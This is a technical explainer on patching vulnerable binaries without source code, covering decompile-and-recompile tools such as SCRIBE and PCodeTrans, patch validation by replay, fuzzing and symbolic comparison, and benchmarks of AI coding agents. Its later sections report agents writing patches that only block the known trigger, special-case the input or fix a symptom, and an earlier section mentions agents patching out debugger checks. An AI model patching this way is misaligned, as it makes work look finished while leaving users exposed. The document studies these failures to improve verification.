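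The patches were large for micropatches. On average, they added 5 to 46 KiB, depending on the flaw, to libraries of 65 to 850 KiB. The tool often replaced whole functions and always reserved a fixed amount of space.

Patching took an average of 14 minutes per library, not counting preparation. For the libpcap flaw, the fixed release differed too much from the old one, so the researchers had to adapt the fix to the old source code by hand. The slowest part was working out which function contained each flaw, because public descriptions often cover what an attacker can do but not where the mistake is. The owner still has to install the patched firmware on the device, which may reject it if it checks signatures.

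### What agents do now

A coding agent could do some of this preparation, since it can read a vulnerability description, compare two versions of the source code and compile the fixed one. It can also write scripts that call angr or Patcherex, which both have Python interfaces. If it uses an assembler and a patching tool, it doesn't have to calculate jump distances itself.

The published examples of agents changing machine code are mostly small in-place edits. In River Raid, Claude chose the byte that gave the player unlimited lives, and Strzaliński wrote it into the file. In the contest programs that Nishizaka and colleagues studied, agents patched out debugger checks on their own.

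As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to measure how well agents repair real binaries by overwriting instructions, adding detours or reassembling the program. Tests of AI patching normally supply the source code. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a typical task, in which the agent gets a bug description and access to the project's source repository.

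The closest test, in *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), measures models without tools. Each of six models received a 64-bit ARM program of about 1,500 bytes, written out as ones and zeros, and a short request for a change. The model had one attempt to supply replacement bytes, and hidden tests then ran the edited program. The 100 tasks ranged from changing a number to adding a check. Each model did every task ten times, with five different amounts of information about the source code, and with or without a disassembler's output.

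| Model | Solved without disassembly | Solved with disassembly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 38% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14% | 22% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 5% | 18% |

Disassembly helped most models far more than information about the source did. When models had disassembly, also giving them source information made no detectable difference, which is encouraging for people who have only the binary. Disassembly also cut the cost per solved task for DeepSeek's model to about a ninth, because the model no longer used most of its output to decode instructions.

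The weaker models often failed because they got the byte order wrong. The disassembler printed each instruction with its highest byte first, while the file stores the lowest byte first. The models copied the printed order, so their edits specified byte sequences that weren't in the file. Software can detect this mistake, and an agent that leaves the encoding to an assembler would avoid it.

Opus 5.5 failed in 11 of its 1,000 runs, and eight of those failures involved a signed comparison. In these tasks, the program already rejected numbers above a maximum, and Opus had to make it reject numbers below a minimum too. If the allowed range is 16 to 65, a compiler can check both limits at once by subtracting 16 and comparing the result with 49 as an unsigned number. Subtracting 16 from a smaller number gives a negative result, which counts as a very large unsigned number, so the program rejects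 it. Opus wrote the subtraction and the comparison correctly but kept the old program's condition, which treated the result as signed, so numbers that were too small still passed.

Chacón Sartori collected 60 answers to these tasks, all given without disassembly or program code. Only 17 were right, and the other 43 all had the same one-bit mistake of keeping the signed condition. When Opus had the disassembly, it solved all of these tasks.

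The study probably overstates how well a model would patch a commercial program without tools. Each task changed one line of source code, whereas a typical security fix changes about seven. None of the tasks that added code required a detour, and nearly all of them used empty space the compiler had left after the function. The edits would also be harder on x86, where instructions vary in length. However, an agent could run the edited program and correct its mistakes, which the models in the study couldn't do.

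Running the program exposes a wrongly signed comparison only if someone tries the right input, such as a number below the minimum in these tasks or a length of −1 in the buffer example. A guide to patching with angr contains this error. Its sample code for a missing length check compares the length with 256 and then uses `jle`, so a length of −1 passes. If the length is above 256, the sample shuts down the whole program. An agent that copied this code would still allow negative lengths to cause the overflow, and would give an attacker an easy way to stop the program.

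## Patching by way of decompiled code

A fix that needs a detour and several new instructions in machine code may take only one line of C. A defender can decompile the faulty function, correct the C, compile it again and link the result into the program, leaving the rest of the file unchanged. The compiler then chooses the instructions and calculates the jump distances.

Working from decompiled code suits language models because their training data contains far more C than machine code. Maintainers of open-source libraries also publish their fixes as changes to source code, and a model can copy such a change into a decompiled function without translating it into machine instructions. In Chacón Sartori's test of direct edits, four of the six models solved at most 6% of the tasks that added logic, such as a guard against dividing by zero, even with disassembly. The other two, Claude Opus 5.5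 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved nearly all of them, so the strongest models may not need C for a small change. But the test programs were tiny, and a single function in a commercial program can be longer than any of them.

Decompilers produce C for people to read, and people can overlook a wrong type or a missing definition. Some of these mistakes show up when the code is recompiled, and others only when it runs.

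### Code that does not compile

Dai and colleagues, whose patching tool SCRIBE appeared in May 2026, cite a study in which only about half of the code from the best decompiler, Hex-Rays, was valid C. Some errors are trivial, such as writing `int[5] name` where C requires `int name[5]`, or putting a symbol like `@` in a name. The output can also be inconsistent, as when a function is declared to return nothing but its result is used elsewhere.

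Most failures occur because a decompiled function refers to types, global variables and other functions without the definitions or declarations the compiler needs. *PCodeTrans* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these omissions on functions from GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic Linux commands, decompiled with Hex-Rays. Only 0.5% of the code compiled on its own. Adding type definitions raised this to 9.6%, then declarations of the called functions to 53.4%, and global variables to 69.0%. A language model then used the compiler's error messages to correct the remaining functions until all of them compiled. With stripped binaries, GPT-5.1 got 99.1% to compile.

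Coding agents are well suited to fixing compile errors, because each error message gives a line number and a reason, and the agent can test another fix within seconds.

### A record that comes apart in memory

The worse errors appear only when the program runs. Dai and colleagues illustrate one with `blake2b_init`, the function whose settings record Hex-Rays mistook for seven separate arrays. The function fills in the record and passes its address to another function, `blake2b_init_param`, which uses the settings to start a hash calculation. In the original binary, the seven arrays lie side by side on the stack:

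| Array in the decompiled code | Bytes below the frame pointer | Bytes used | Fields in the original record |
|---|---|---|---|
| `v4` | 80 | 4 | `digest_length`, `key_length`, `fanout`, `depth` |
| `v5` | 76 | 4 | `leaf_length` |
| `v6` | 72 | 4 | `node_offset` |
| `v7` | 68 | 6 | `xof_length`, `node_depth`, `inner_length` |
| `s` | 62 | 14 | `reserved` |
| `v9` | 48 | 16 | `salt` |
| `v10` | 32 | 16 | A last 16-byte field |

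The frame pointer is the address in `rbp`, and the function locates its local variables by their offsets from it. The decompiled code ends by passing the address of `v4` to `blake2b_init_param`, which reads 64 bytes starting there. In the original program, every field is at the correct offset within those bytes.

But C doesn't require separate variables to be next to each other in memory. When Dai and colleagues recompiled the function in the ordinary way, the compiler put the first array 4 bytes below the frame pointer and the next one 60 bytes below it. `blake2b_init_param` still read 64 bytes from the start of the first array, but only the first four were right, so the hash calculation went wrong. The other 60 came from beyond the function's variables, where the stack normally holds the saved frame pointer, the return address and the caller's data.

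The mistake isn't visible in the C code, which compiles and stores the correct value in every assignment. Recompiling the function breaks it even if no one has edited it. A defender who had just added a correct security check would see the tests fail and would probably suspect the check.

Someone who recognised that the seven arrays form one record could fix the C code by replacing them with a single 64-byte array. This would restore the layout under any compiler, because the bytes of a single array always stay together. The hard part is recognising the record. Dai and colleagues report that 58% of the failures in DecLLM, an earlier system that used a language model to repair decompiled code, involved data structures.

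Wrong types can change a program's behaviour too. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the original program tested whether a stored byte was negative. Hex-Rays declared the byte unsigned, so the test was never true in the recompiled program and the code that depended on it never ran.

### Connecting the function to the old program

The existing code must be able to call the recompiled function, sometimes through a pointer (a stored address) that no tool has identified. The new function must also be able to reach the functions and data it uses at their old addresses. A linker normally makes these connections using object files, which the compiler produces for each part of a program and which list the names still to be resolved. A defender who has only the finished binary doesn't have these files for the old code.

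Reiter, Tay and colleagues (2022) solved this for 32-bit x86 Linux programs in *Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation*. Their method, PRD, writes a detour over the start of the old function. The detour passes extra arguments containing the addresses the new function needs, and a few lines of assembly then remove these arguments from the stack. Each address takes seven more bytes of the old function's space, so a very short function may not have room. Cui and colleagues also object that the extra arguments and assembly make the C harder for a language model to work with.

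### Partially recompilable decompilation

PRD is named for recompiling only the functions that matter for the repair. Reiter and colleagues could fully recompile just 1.7% of their C programs, but they could recompile most individual functions. In 2022 they reported that 70 to 89% of functions recompiled, counting only programs for which the decompiler had recovered all the necessary types. In the largest test set, 54 of 100 programs met that condition. Their later journal version drops the condition and reports 79% for that set and 45% across all three sets. When a function did recompile, the resulting binary passed the same tests as the original in 92.9% of cases (93.0% in the journal version).

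PRD first compared the functions that ran during normal tests with those that ran during a crash, and selected the most suspicious ones. This selection included a relevant function in 299 of 316 cases. GenProg and Prophet, two repair tools that predate today's language models, then made small changes to the decompiled C, such as deleting or moving a line, and tested each version.

One of their successful repairs was to a card game that limits how often a player can split a hand. The program added one to a counter before checking the limit, so refused attempts also raised the count, which could eventually overflow. The repair moved the addition below the check, as a programmer would have done.

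Together, the tools mitigated 85 of 148 defects in programs from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, including 20 that the contest's winner, Mayhem, had not patched. Reiter and colleagues conclude that the tools do as well with decompiled code as with the full source. That conclusion seems too generous to decompiled code, because the tools couldn't start on many of the defects when they had the source. Prophet, for example, mitigated 57 of the 79 defects it started on with the source, and 52 of the 157 it started on with decompiled code.

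A smaller comparison of 30 defects better separates the effects of narrowing the search and decompiling the code. GenProg and Prophet produced 28 patches from the full source, 34 from the original source of only the suspicious functions, and 18 from the decompiled versions of those functions. Narrowing the search helped, and decompiling the code reduced the number of patches by about half.

"Mitigated" means only that the attack failed and the normal tests passed. One patch left the flaw in place but added a stray bracket to a list of pending operators, which made the program report an error before the attack could succeed.

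Reiter and colleagues found that recompiling a vulnerable function in a tool for reading PDF files stopped an attack before anyone had corrected the code. Hex-Rays had added so many local variables to the function that recompiling it rearranged the stack. Anyone who tested the new binary only against that attack would have thought the vulnerability was fixed. The researchers then corrected the code by hand, changing fewer than three lines.

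### How SCRIBE keeps the original layout

PRD depends on the decompiler to describe memory correctly. SCRIBE instead copies the memory layout from the original binary, so the recompiled function can work even if the decompiled C describes its data wrongly. SCRIBE has three parts, which Dai and colleagues call the decompiler, the recompiler and the patcher.

SCRIBE's decompiler component runs Hex-Rays or Ghidra on the chosen function and corrects the output. It repairs malformed names, defines the types those tools invent, and replaces some placeholder operations with the machine instructions they stand for. If the number of arguments is unclear, SCRIBE assumes the larger number, because a called function ignores an extra argument but uses whatever value happens to be in the register if one is missing. The component also records each local variable's stack location and the addresses of the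 functions and global data that the code uses.

The recompiler is a modified version of Clang, a widely used C compiler. Clang normally assigns positions to local variables late in compilation, but it can reserve fixed positions for items such as arguments the caller left on the stack. SCRIBE uses this feature to put every original variable back in its old position. In `blake2b_init`, the seven arrays are side by side again and the hash is correct, even though the C code still doesn't group them into a record. Variables added by the fix go elsewhere on the stack.

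The patcher builds on Patcherex2, a general tool for modifying binaries. The patcher gives the linker a list of addresses from the original binary, with entries such as `printf = 0x401050`, so the new code can call existing functions directly. If the new function is small enough, the patcher writes it over the old one. Otherwise, it puts the new function in unused padding or a new segment and places a detour at the old function's address, which also redirects calls made through pointers.

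To test this, Dai and colleagues decompiled each function in Coreutils and in a set of Cyber Grand Challenge programs, recompiled it without changes, put it back and ran the program's tests. They replaced one function at a time, in programs compiled at four optimisation levels.

| Result | Hex-Rays | Ghidra |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled after the corrections to the C | 84.1% | 49.4% |
| Also passed the tests with no further help | 66.2% | 43.3% |
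| Compiled but failed the tests | 17.9% | 6.1% |
| Share of those failures that SCRIBE repaired | 80.9% | 53.3% |
| Worked in the end | 80.7% | 46.5% |

The paper's headline figure, about 81% of previously incorrect functions repaired, is the 80.9% in the fourth row and covers only Hex-Rays functions that compiled but failed the tests. The share of all Hex-Rays functions that eventually worked is almost the same by coincidence.

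These averages include programs compiled without optimisation, which are easier to decompile than most released software. For Coreutils at the common optimisation level `-O2`, 69% of functions worked, so a defender would have to patch nearly a third of them some other way. In some of the remaining failures, Hex-Rays detected only one of the two values that a function returned in separate registers. In others, it got the sizes of many variables wrong.

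### Real flaws patched with SCRIBE

Dai and colleagues then searched ten years of published flaws in Coreutils and five years in Binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. They found 14 flaws with a public input that reliably caused a crash. SCRIBE patched 13 of them, and the patched programs passed their tests and no longer crashed on that input. The remaining flaw, CVE-2021-20284 in `nm`, involved an unusual use of a function pointer that SCRIBE doesn't yet handle.

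Each fix took under five minutes, but the researchers had the official source change to copy from. The repair of CVE-2020-16593 shows what copying involves. A program in Binutils duplicated a file name without checking that there was one. The official fix adds the second half of this condition:

```c
if (var->file == NULL && spec_var->file != NULL)
```

In the decompiled function, the corrected line looks like this:

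```c
if (!*((_QWORD *)v27 + 2) && v37[2])
```

A `_QWORD` is eight bytes, so the first half of the condition reads the value 16 bytes past the start of a record. The program stores `file` there, but the decompiled code doesn't include that field's name. A reader can find the right line because the surrounding code treats the neighbouring field `name` similarly, and because the next step calls `strdup`, a library function that copies text. Once the reader has found the line, the fix takes a few characters.

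The compiled patch is much larger than the edit. The functions that Dai and colleagues recompiled had a median length of 277 lines and a maximum of more than 2,000. A reviewer therefore has to trust a new version of the whole function, whereas MRAM's micropatches change only a few instructions. Binaries patched with SCRIBE also tend to grow.

### People and models with and without SCRIBE

To test whether others could use the method, Dai and colleagues recruited 18 people who understood basic C but didn't need experience with decompilers. Each participant patched three of the flaws once with SCRIBE and once without, in random order, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. The easiest fix corrected the name of a global variable, the next removed an unnecessary memory reallocation, and the hardest added the missing check described above. Participants received the binary, the official source change,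 the decompiled function, a script to recompile their code and insert it into the binary, and a test.

With SCRIBE, they succeeded in all 54 attempts. Without it, they succeeded in two (3.7%), both times on the reallocation flaw.

The recorded times suggest that writing a fix was easier than getting it to work. Without SCRIBE, participants took two to five minutes on average to write a patch, depending on the flaw, and most spent the rest of the half hour trying to make it work. With SCRIBE, they finished the whole task in two to five minutes on average. (The paper's text gives an average of seven minutes, which its own list of times contradicts.) Some participants without SCRIBE began to doubt a correct patch when the program failed. Debuggers rarely helped, because these participants didn't recognise that the stack layout was the problem.

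The study compares SCRIBE with ordinary recompilation, so the 3.7% is weak evidence of how specialists who edit machine code directly would perform. Correcting the name of a global variable, for example, may require changing only one address in the binary. A specialist with a disassembler might have done that within the half hour.

Dai and colleagues gave the same three flaws to three language models from 2025. Each model tried each flaw three times with SCRIBE and three times without, for 27 trials per condition. The models received the same materials as the participants: the official source change, the decompiled function and the test. They could also submit patches, run the tests, decompile other functions with Ghidra and run any shell command, including a debugger. Each trial allowed up to 30 patches and 30 minutes.

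| Model | Solved with SCRIBE | Average time | Solved without SCRIBE | Average number of patches tried | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9 of 9 | 12 seconds | 0 of 9 | 6.0 | 2.8 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 of 9 | 18 seconds | 0 of 9 | 5.8 | 6.3 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 9 of 9 | 40 seconds | 0 of 9 | 30.0 | 18.7 minutes |

With SCRIBE, the models almost always succeeded with their first patch. Without it, their first patch was typically correct too, but the tests failed because ordinary recompilation broke the function around the fix. None of the models found this cause, and they typically abandoned the correct patch and tried worse ones. The bottleneck for these models was therefore the tools, not their ability to write the fix.

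GPT-5's failures are the most convincing because it used all 30 attempts every time, while Claude and Gemini stopped after about six with most of their time left. A more persistent agent might have done better, and agents have become more persistent since 2025.

The successes are also narrower than the "fully automated patching" that Dai and colleagues see as a possibility. Someone had already found the flaw, identified the function and supplied the fix as source code, so the models only had to transfer a known change of a few lines. Coreutils and Binutils are small, well-known open-source projects, and the models had probably seen their source code in training, which would help them recognise `v27 + 2` as the field `file`. A defender who has to patch a vendor's proprietary program without an official fix has a harder job. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of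 this test with newer agents, or a version in which the agent has to find the flaw and devise the fix before recompiling.

### Showing the model where the program goes wrong

Cui and colleagues' results suggest that models can repair memory layouts themselves if they get better information. In SCRIBE's test, the models could use a debugger, but nothing directed them to the stack. PCodeTrans, published in March 2026, finds where the recompiled function starts to misbehave and reports that location to the model.

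PCodeTrans compiles the decompiled function as a small library and loads it alongside the unmodified program. A detour in memory sends calls to the new version, and PCodeTrans runs the program's official tests. If a test fails, PCodeTrans first uses AddressSanitizer, which detects invalid memory accesses. If the failure persists, it runs the program once with the old function and once with the new one, stops both runs at matching points, and compares their variables and the paths they take. The model receives the differences, edits the C and tries again, up to three times.

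In one case, Hex-Rays made much the same mistake as in `blake2b_init`, splitting a 28-byte area of the stack into a 24-byte array and a separate four-byte number. Another function filled the whole area, so the number became 16,893 in the original program, but it was 0 in the recompiled version. Given this difference, the model extended the array to 28 bytes and read the number from its last four.

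| Programs | Functions that compiled but failed tests | Repaired with GPT-5.1 | All functions that compiled and passed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreutils | 320 | 245 (77%) | 99.55% |
| Coreutils, stripped | 451 | 239 (53%) | 96.84% |
| Binutils | 153 | 122 (80%) | 99.89% |
| Binutils, stripped | 353 | 208 (59%) | 98.38% |

The last column overstates success because a function that the tests never run counts as a pass. The repair rates are more informative. GPT-5.1 fixed most of the functions known to misbehave, though only a little over half when the binary was stripped. The repair rate also varied by model. DeepSeek-V3 repaired 141 of the 320 unstripped Coreutils functions.

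PCodeTrans reproduces a function's behaviour and doesn't fix flaws. Its feedback comes from comparing the new version with the old one, and a security patch is supposed to make them differ. A defender could still use it by first getting the decompiled function to match the original and then adding the fix. PCodeTrans replaces the function only in memory, so the defender would also need something like SCRIBE's patcher to produce a permanently patched file.

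Calls through pointers remained difficult. In one stripped program, Hex-Rays showed such a call with no arguments, although the machine code loaded a value into the register `rdi` just before it. The recompiled code omitted that load. PCodeTrans located the faulty call, but it compared the variables in the C code and not the registers, so the model couldn't tell which argument was missing. A person found it by reading the machine instructions. A coding agent with a disassembler could also read them, as the agent examining DX-Ball did when a function's input was missing.

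Cui and colleagues also found that code tidied up for human readers is a poor starting point. They gave every tool the same supporting definitions and tested the results without correcting them. Of the raw Hex-Rays functions from Coreutils, 66% compiled and passed the tests, compared with 25% after SK2Decompile rewrote them to be more readable. The rewritten code contained invented data structures and changed names, which broke its links to the rest of the program. An agent might therefore use the tidied version to understand a function but edit the raw one.

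All these results come from Linux programs on x86 processors. Dai and colleagues say that SCRIBE's design would also work for ARM, but unstable tests and slow emulation kept them from evaluating it properly there. The method is therefore least tested on routers and other embedded devices, which are among the equipment that most needs it.

### Recompiling whole programs

If every function could be recompiled, a defender could treat the decompiled program as ordinary source code and never need detours. Even a low error rate makes this difficult. PCodeTrans got 96.84% of functions in the stripped Coreutils programs to pass, but only 26% of the programs had no failing function, even with functions replaced one at a time. A standalone program also needs its global data, which decompilers often break into pieces, as they do with records on the stack.

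In September, Huang, Liu and Chi (2026) came closer in *Recompilation Is Not Enough*. They used fixed rules and a language model, which the paper doesn't name, to repair 104 complete Coreutils programs. The model first used compiler and linker errors to try to get each program to build. It then received short summaries of failed tests, such as a wrong line of output, and had up to three rounds to correct the behaviour. Of the 104 programs, 91 (87.5%) compiled and passed the tests chosen for them, nine never compiled, and four compiled but still behaved wrongly. The experiment used 6.87 million tokens, or about 66,000 per program.

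This is a large advance on the 1.7% of complete programs that Reiter and colleagues could recompile in 2022, though the programs and methods differ. The repair also used aids that a defender may lack, including recovered symbols, hints about data layout, and official tests. The model may also have memorized some of the Coreutils source code.

The repair of `cut`, a command that extracts columns from text, shows how much depended on the tests. The first version to compile ran normally and passed a few simple checks, but it failed three of the five official tests because of errors in its output, help text and exit codes. The model needed two more rounds to correct these errors.

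## Checking a patch without source code or the original tests

A defender patching a vendor's program seldom has official tests like those that guided the repair of `cut`, because vendors normally keep such tests with the source code. But the defender has the old binary, which still runs, and often an input that triggers the flaw.

### What counts as a correct patch

A correct patch meets two conditions. It blocks every input that triggers the flaw, and it leaves the program's behaviour on all other valid inputs unchanged. Let P be the old program, P′ the patched one, T the set of inputs that trigger the flaw, and V the set of valid inputs. Then:

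- for every x in T, P′ handles x without the flaw occurring;
- for every x in V that is not in T, P′(x) = P(x).

P(x) stands for everything the program does with x that its users rely on, such as its output, the files it writes and the errors it reports. A program that quits immediately meets the first condition, and the unpatched program meets the second.

Some valid inputs also trigger the bug. For example, an image with unusual but permitted dimensions might overflow a buffer. The patched program should display that image, so a patch that rejects it is safe but loses a feature. Testers can't get the correct output from the original program because it crashes on the image.

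The router in the earlier example copies a device name into a 64-byte buffer, so T contains every name of 64 characters or more, whether it arrives over the network or from a settings file. A proof-of-concept input is only one member of T, such as a name made of 300 As. A patch could stop that input by rejecting names over 200 characters, rejecting names made of one repeated letter, or removing the naming feature. Limiting names to 64 characters, one more than is safe, would also stop it.

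### Replaying the trigger

Replaying the input that triggers the flaw is still the first check to run, because a patch that fails it is certainly wrong. Before testing the patch, the defender should confirm that the input crashes the unpatched binary on the same machine. Flaws that depend on timing need several runs, since they may not cause a crash every time.

A run without a crash doesn't prove that the flaw wasn't triggered. Researchers who have the source code usually compile AddressSanitizer's memory checks into the program. An ordinary binary lacks these checks, so a single byte written past a buffer may go unnoticed if it lands in unused space. Tools such as Valgrind can monitor an unmodified binary's heap, but they miss many overflows on the stack. The attack may also fail for a reason unrelated to the fix, as when Reiter and colleagues stopped one just by recompiling the vulnerable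 function.

The best evidence of how much a replay misses comes from agents patching with source code. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (October 2026) covers 112 past flaws in 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. The agents received a description of each flaw and wrote a patch. The researchers then replayed the trigger ten times, ran the project's existing tests, and finally ran a test the agents had not seen, which the project's developers had added when they fixed the flaw.

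| Model | Stopped the trigger | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new test | Stopped the trigger but failed the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

Even with the strongest of these models, about a third of the patches that stopped the trigger failed the developers' test. Much of the software that people patch as binaries is written in C and C++. In those languages, Sonnet 4.0's patches stopped the trigger in 23 of 25 cases but passed the developers' test in only nine, though this is a small sample with an older model.

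One of the flaws was in `range()`, a PHP function that produces a list of values between two limits. The call `range(9.9, [])`, whose second limit is an empty list, made PHP treat a non-text value as text and crash. The official fix corrects the test that decides which inputs are text. A more defensive patch adds a check just before the crash and reports an error unless both limits are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But PHP also allows one limit to be a number and the other to be text that contains a number, as in `range(9.9, '0')`. The official fix returns the right list for that call, while the defensive patch rejects it.

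A patch can fail the developers' test and still be safe. The defensive patch does block the crash, and a reasonable fix can fail a test written for a different one. The figures therefore measure agreement with the developers more directly than security. Still, a patch that breaks calls programmers rely on fails the second condition.

The existing tests caught few of these errors, so even a vendor's original tests wouldn't reliably show whether a patch is correct. Seeing the trigger didn't help the agents write much better patches either. In Go, where the trigger was a short readable program, giving it to Sonnet 4.0 increased the share of patches that blocked the trigger from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' test rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. In C and C++, where the triggers included raw files that are hard to read, both shares stayed the same, which may be because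 the agents already had a crash report.

### Variants and fuzzing

A defender can test more of T by generating variants of the trigger with a fuzzer, a program that runs another program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs and records which ones crash it. The fuzzer AFL++ has a crash exploration mode, which repeatedly alters a crashing input and keeps the versions that still cause a crash. These often reach the same flaw by different paths through the code. The defender can use this mode on the old binary, replay the crashing inputs on the patched one, and then fuzz the patched binary as well.

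In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (May 2026), Wang, Basque and colleagues measured how many bad patches this catches. Their source-level study used 178 flaws in 30 C and C++ projects to compare Codex with two specialised patching agents, PatchAgent and their own Kumushi, all running GPT-5.2. Patches that passed a replay and the project's tests were then tested against variants from 12 hours of fuzzing. Security researchers examined the surviving patches from Codex and Kumushi and judged whether each one repaired the cause of the flaw or only a symptom.

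| Agent | Passed replay and tests | Of those, failed fuzzing | Passed every automatic check | Of those, fixed only a symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | 154 | 26 | 128 | Not assessed |
| Codex | 174 | 21 | 153 | 34 |
| Kumushi | 175 | 23 | 152 | 23 |

Experts rejected 57 of the 305 patches (19%) that had passed every automatic check. Including those that failed fuzzing, 55 of Codex's 174 apparently successful patches (32%) were inadequate, as were 46 of Kumushi's 175 (26%). The experts' rejections are judgements. Three people rated each patch, and any two of them agreed 81% of the time on Codex's patches and 86% of the time on Kumushi's. A patch that fixes only a symptom may still block every route an attacker could use in practice, but nobody has shown that it does.

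A crash during fuzzing proves that something is still wrong, although it may be a different flaw. A run without a crash is much weaker evidence that the patch works. If a share p of the inputs that the fuzzer might generate still trigger the flaw, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A million clean runs would therefore give 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million such inputs trigger the flaw. This is only a rough guide because real fuzzers don't choose inputs independently, and an attacker doesn't choose them at random.

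Fuzzing is also harder without source code. AFL++ normally relies on code that the compiler inserts to track which parts of the program run. For a binary, it has to use slower methods, such as running the program in an emulator. Wang and colleagues could use the projects' existing fuzzing set-ups, but a defender with a router's firmware would have to build their own.

### How patches go wrong

Of the 57 symptom fixes in Wang and colleagues' study, the most common type, with 20, added a check at the place where the program crashed. Another nine put a check further along, after the faulty value had spread. Sixteen hid the effects of a bad value or a corrupted state without preventing it. Three, all from Codex, blocked the particular trigger. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* lists similar shortcuts, including disabling the affected feature and treating the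 known input as a special case.

A flaw in libsndfile, a library for reading audio files, shows how an agent can find the right repair and then abandon it. One compressed format stores sound in blocks, each with a short header. After the header, the decoder reads four bytes per channel at a time, so the data in a stereo block must be a multiple of eight bytes long. If a malformed file has 20 bytes of data in a block, the decoder starts a third group of eight with only four bytes left, and it can write past the end of its buffer.

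The sound fix is to check the block size when the program opens the file and reject any size that doesn't fit. Codex stated this condition in its reasoning, but after reading several related functions, it dropped the condition and added checks inside the decoding loop to skip writes outside the buffer. This patch stops the overflow at that point, but the program still works with a file whose stated sizes contradict each other. Kumushi's prompt listed the function that opens the file first, and Kumushi added the check there.

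Codex did better on a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The program crashed while executing instructions that an earlier stage had generated wrongly. Kumushi added a check where the program crashed, while Codex wrote a disassembler for the instructions, found that a jump led to the wrong byte, and corrected the stage that had caused the error.

### Comparing the old program with the new one

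The second condition requires a different check, since a patch can withstand every attack and still break ordinary use. The old binary shows what the program did before the patch, so the defender runs both versions on the same inputs and investigates every difference.

CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026) describes how to compare two versions of a program. Both must start from identical copies of the same state, such as router settings. The comparison should include files, network requests and error messages as well as the visible output. Clocks and random numbers need fixed values, or every run will differ. Ignoring too many of the fields that keep changing can hide damage.

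If firmware is hard to run outside its device, the defender can run just the changed function in an emulator. The defender starts the old and new versions with the same register and memory contents, then compares their return values and memory writes. CodeReport Global mentions a programmer who checks reconstructed functions this way and also compares their memory accesses. A patch may use extra registers or stack space, so the comparison should cover only what the rest of the program can observe.

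The test inputs have to reach the changed code, and an agent can help write them. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, used an agent this way on programs translated from COBOL, an old business language, into Java. The agent looked for inputs that followed new paths through both versions. When it got stuck, an analysis tool identified the condition blocking it. On an internal program modelled on real business software, the tests covered 91.9% of the branches (the possible outcomes at the program's decision points). The old and new versions agreed in every accepted test. This was also source-level work, and it covered only three programs of 430 to 4,114 lines.

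High coverage doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. In the router example, names of 10 and 300 characters cover both outcomes of the length check but don't show whether the limit is 63 or 64. The inputs should also include names near the limit, with 62, 63, 64 and 65 characters.

The old program is a reliable reference only for inputs outside T. For example, it might accept a 64-character name, corrupt one byte and still produce normal output, while a correctly patched program would report an error. An automatic comparison would flag this difference, and someone who understands the flaw would have to recognise it as intended.

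### Comparing the changed function symbolically

Symbolic comparison can cover all inputs to a small function at once. Symbolic execution turns the old and new instructions into formulas, and a constraint solver then searches for inputs that make their results differ or proves that none exist.

In the length check from the section on machine code, the patch replaced a signed comparison with an unsigned one. The tool would have the solver look for a 32-bit length x on which the two disagree:

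(x ≤ 64, signed) ≠ (x ≤ 64, unsigned)

The solutions are exactly the values from 0x80000000 to 0xFFFFFFFF, the negative lengths that the patch was meant to reject. If the defender restricts x to values from 0 to 0x7FFFFFFF, the solver finds no solution. This proves that the patch changes the result only for negative lengths. A computer could also try all 4,294,967,296 lengths one by one, but it couldn't try every combination of two or three such numbers.

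The defender still has to decide whether the difference is correct. A solver can't determine whether some caller relies on negative lengths. The proof also depends on accurate formulas for the instructions and on assumptions about memory and the functions that the code calls. Comparing one function at a time usually assumes that nothing else changes the function's data while it runs, so it wouldn't detect the missing lock in the Windows printing service.

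PATE, from DARPA's micropatching programme, compares binaries this way. Larger functions can have too many paths to analyse, and the formulas for memory grow quickly. Wang and colleagues' test of a third specialised patching agent, LoopRepair, suggests how demanding the analysis can be. LoopRepair locates flaws with the symbolic execution tool KLEE, which could be set up for 68 of the 178 flaws and gave usable output for five. Those were whole programs, so the result doesn't show that comparing a single short function would fail as often.

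### Reading the changed instructions

A byte-by-byte comparison of the old and new files shows every change. For a micropatch, there may be only a few changed instructions, and a reviewer can confirm that the rest of the file is the same. The reviewer can then check whether a comparison is signed, whether a limit is off by one, and whether the error path releases any lock or memory the function has taken. If the function was recompiled instead, almost every instruction in it may differ, even if the fix was one line of C.

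A small study of agents as reviewers suggests this difference matters. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, researchers took finished rewrites of source code from their own product and removed one check from each. Agents received the code and a log of the work. A hidden test failed until they restored the check. When code had only moved and the log showed old and new versions side by side, the agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. They restored it in two of 17 sessions with a 693-line rewrite and in eight of 74 with a 2,782-line rewrite.

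The length of the rewrite may be only part of the reason. In another rewrite, each old check had one matching rule in the new code, and agents restored the missing check in all 11 sessions. The study used one company's TypeScript code and didn't isolate the cause. But the results support keeping patches small, or at least listing each check in the old function and its counterpart in the new one.

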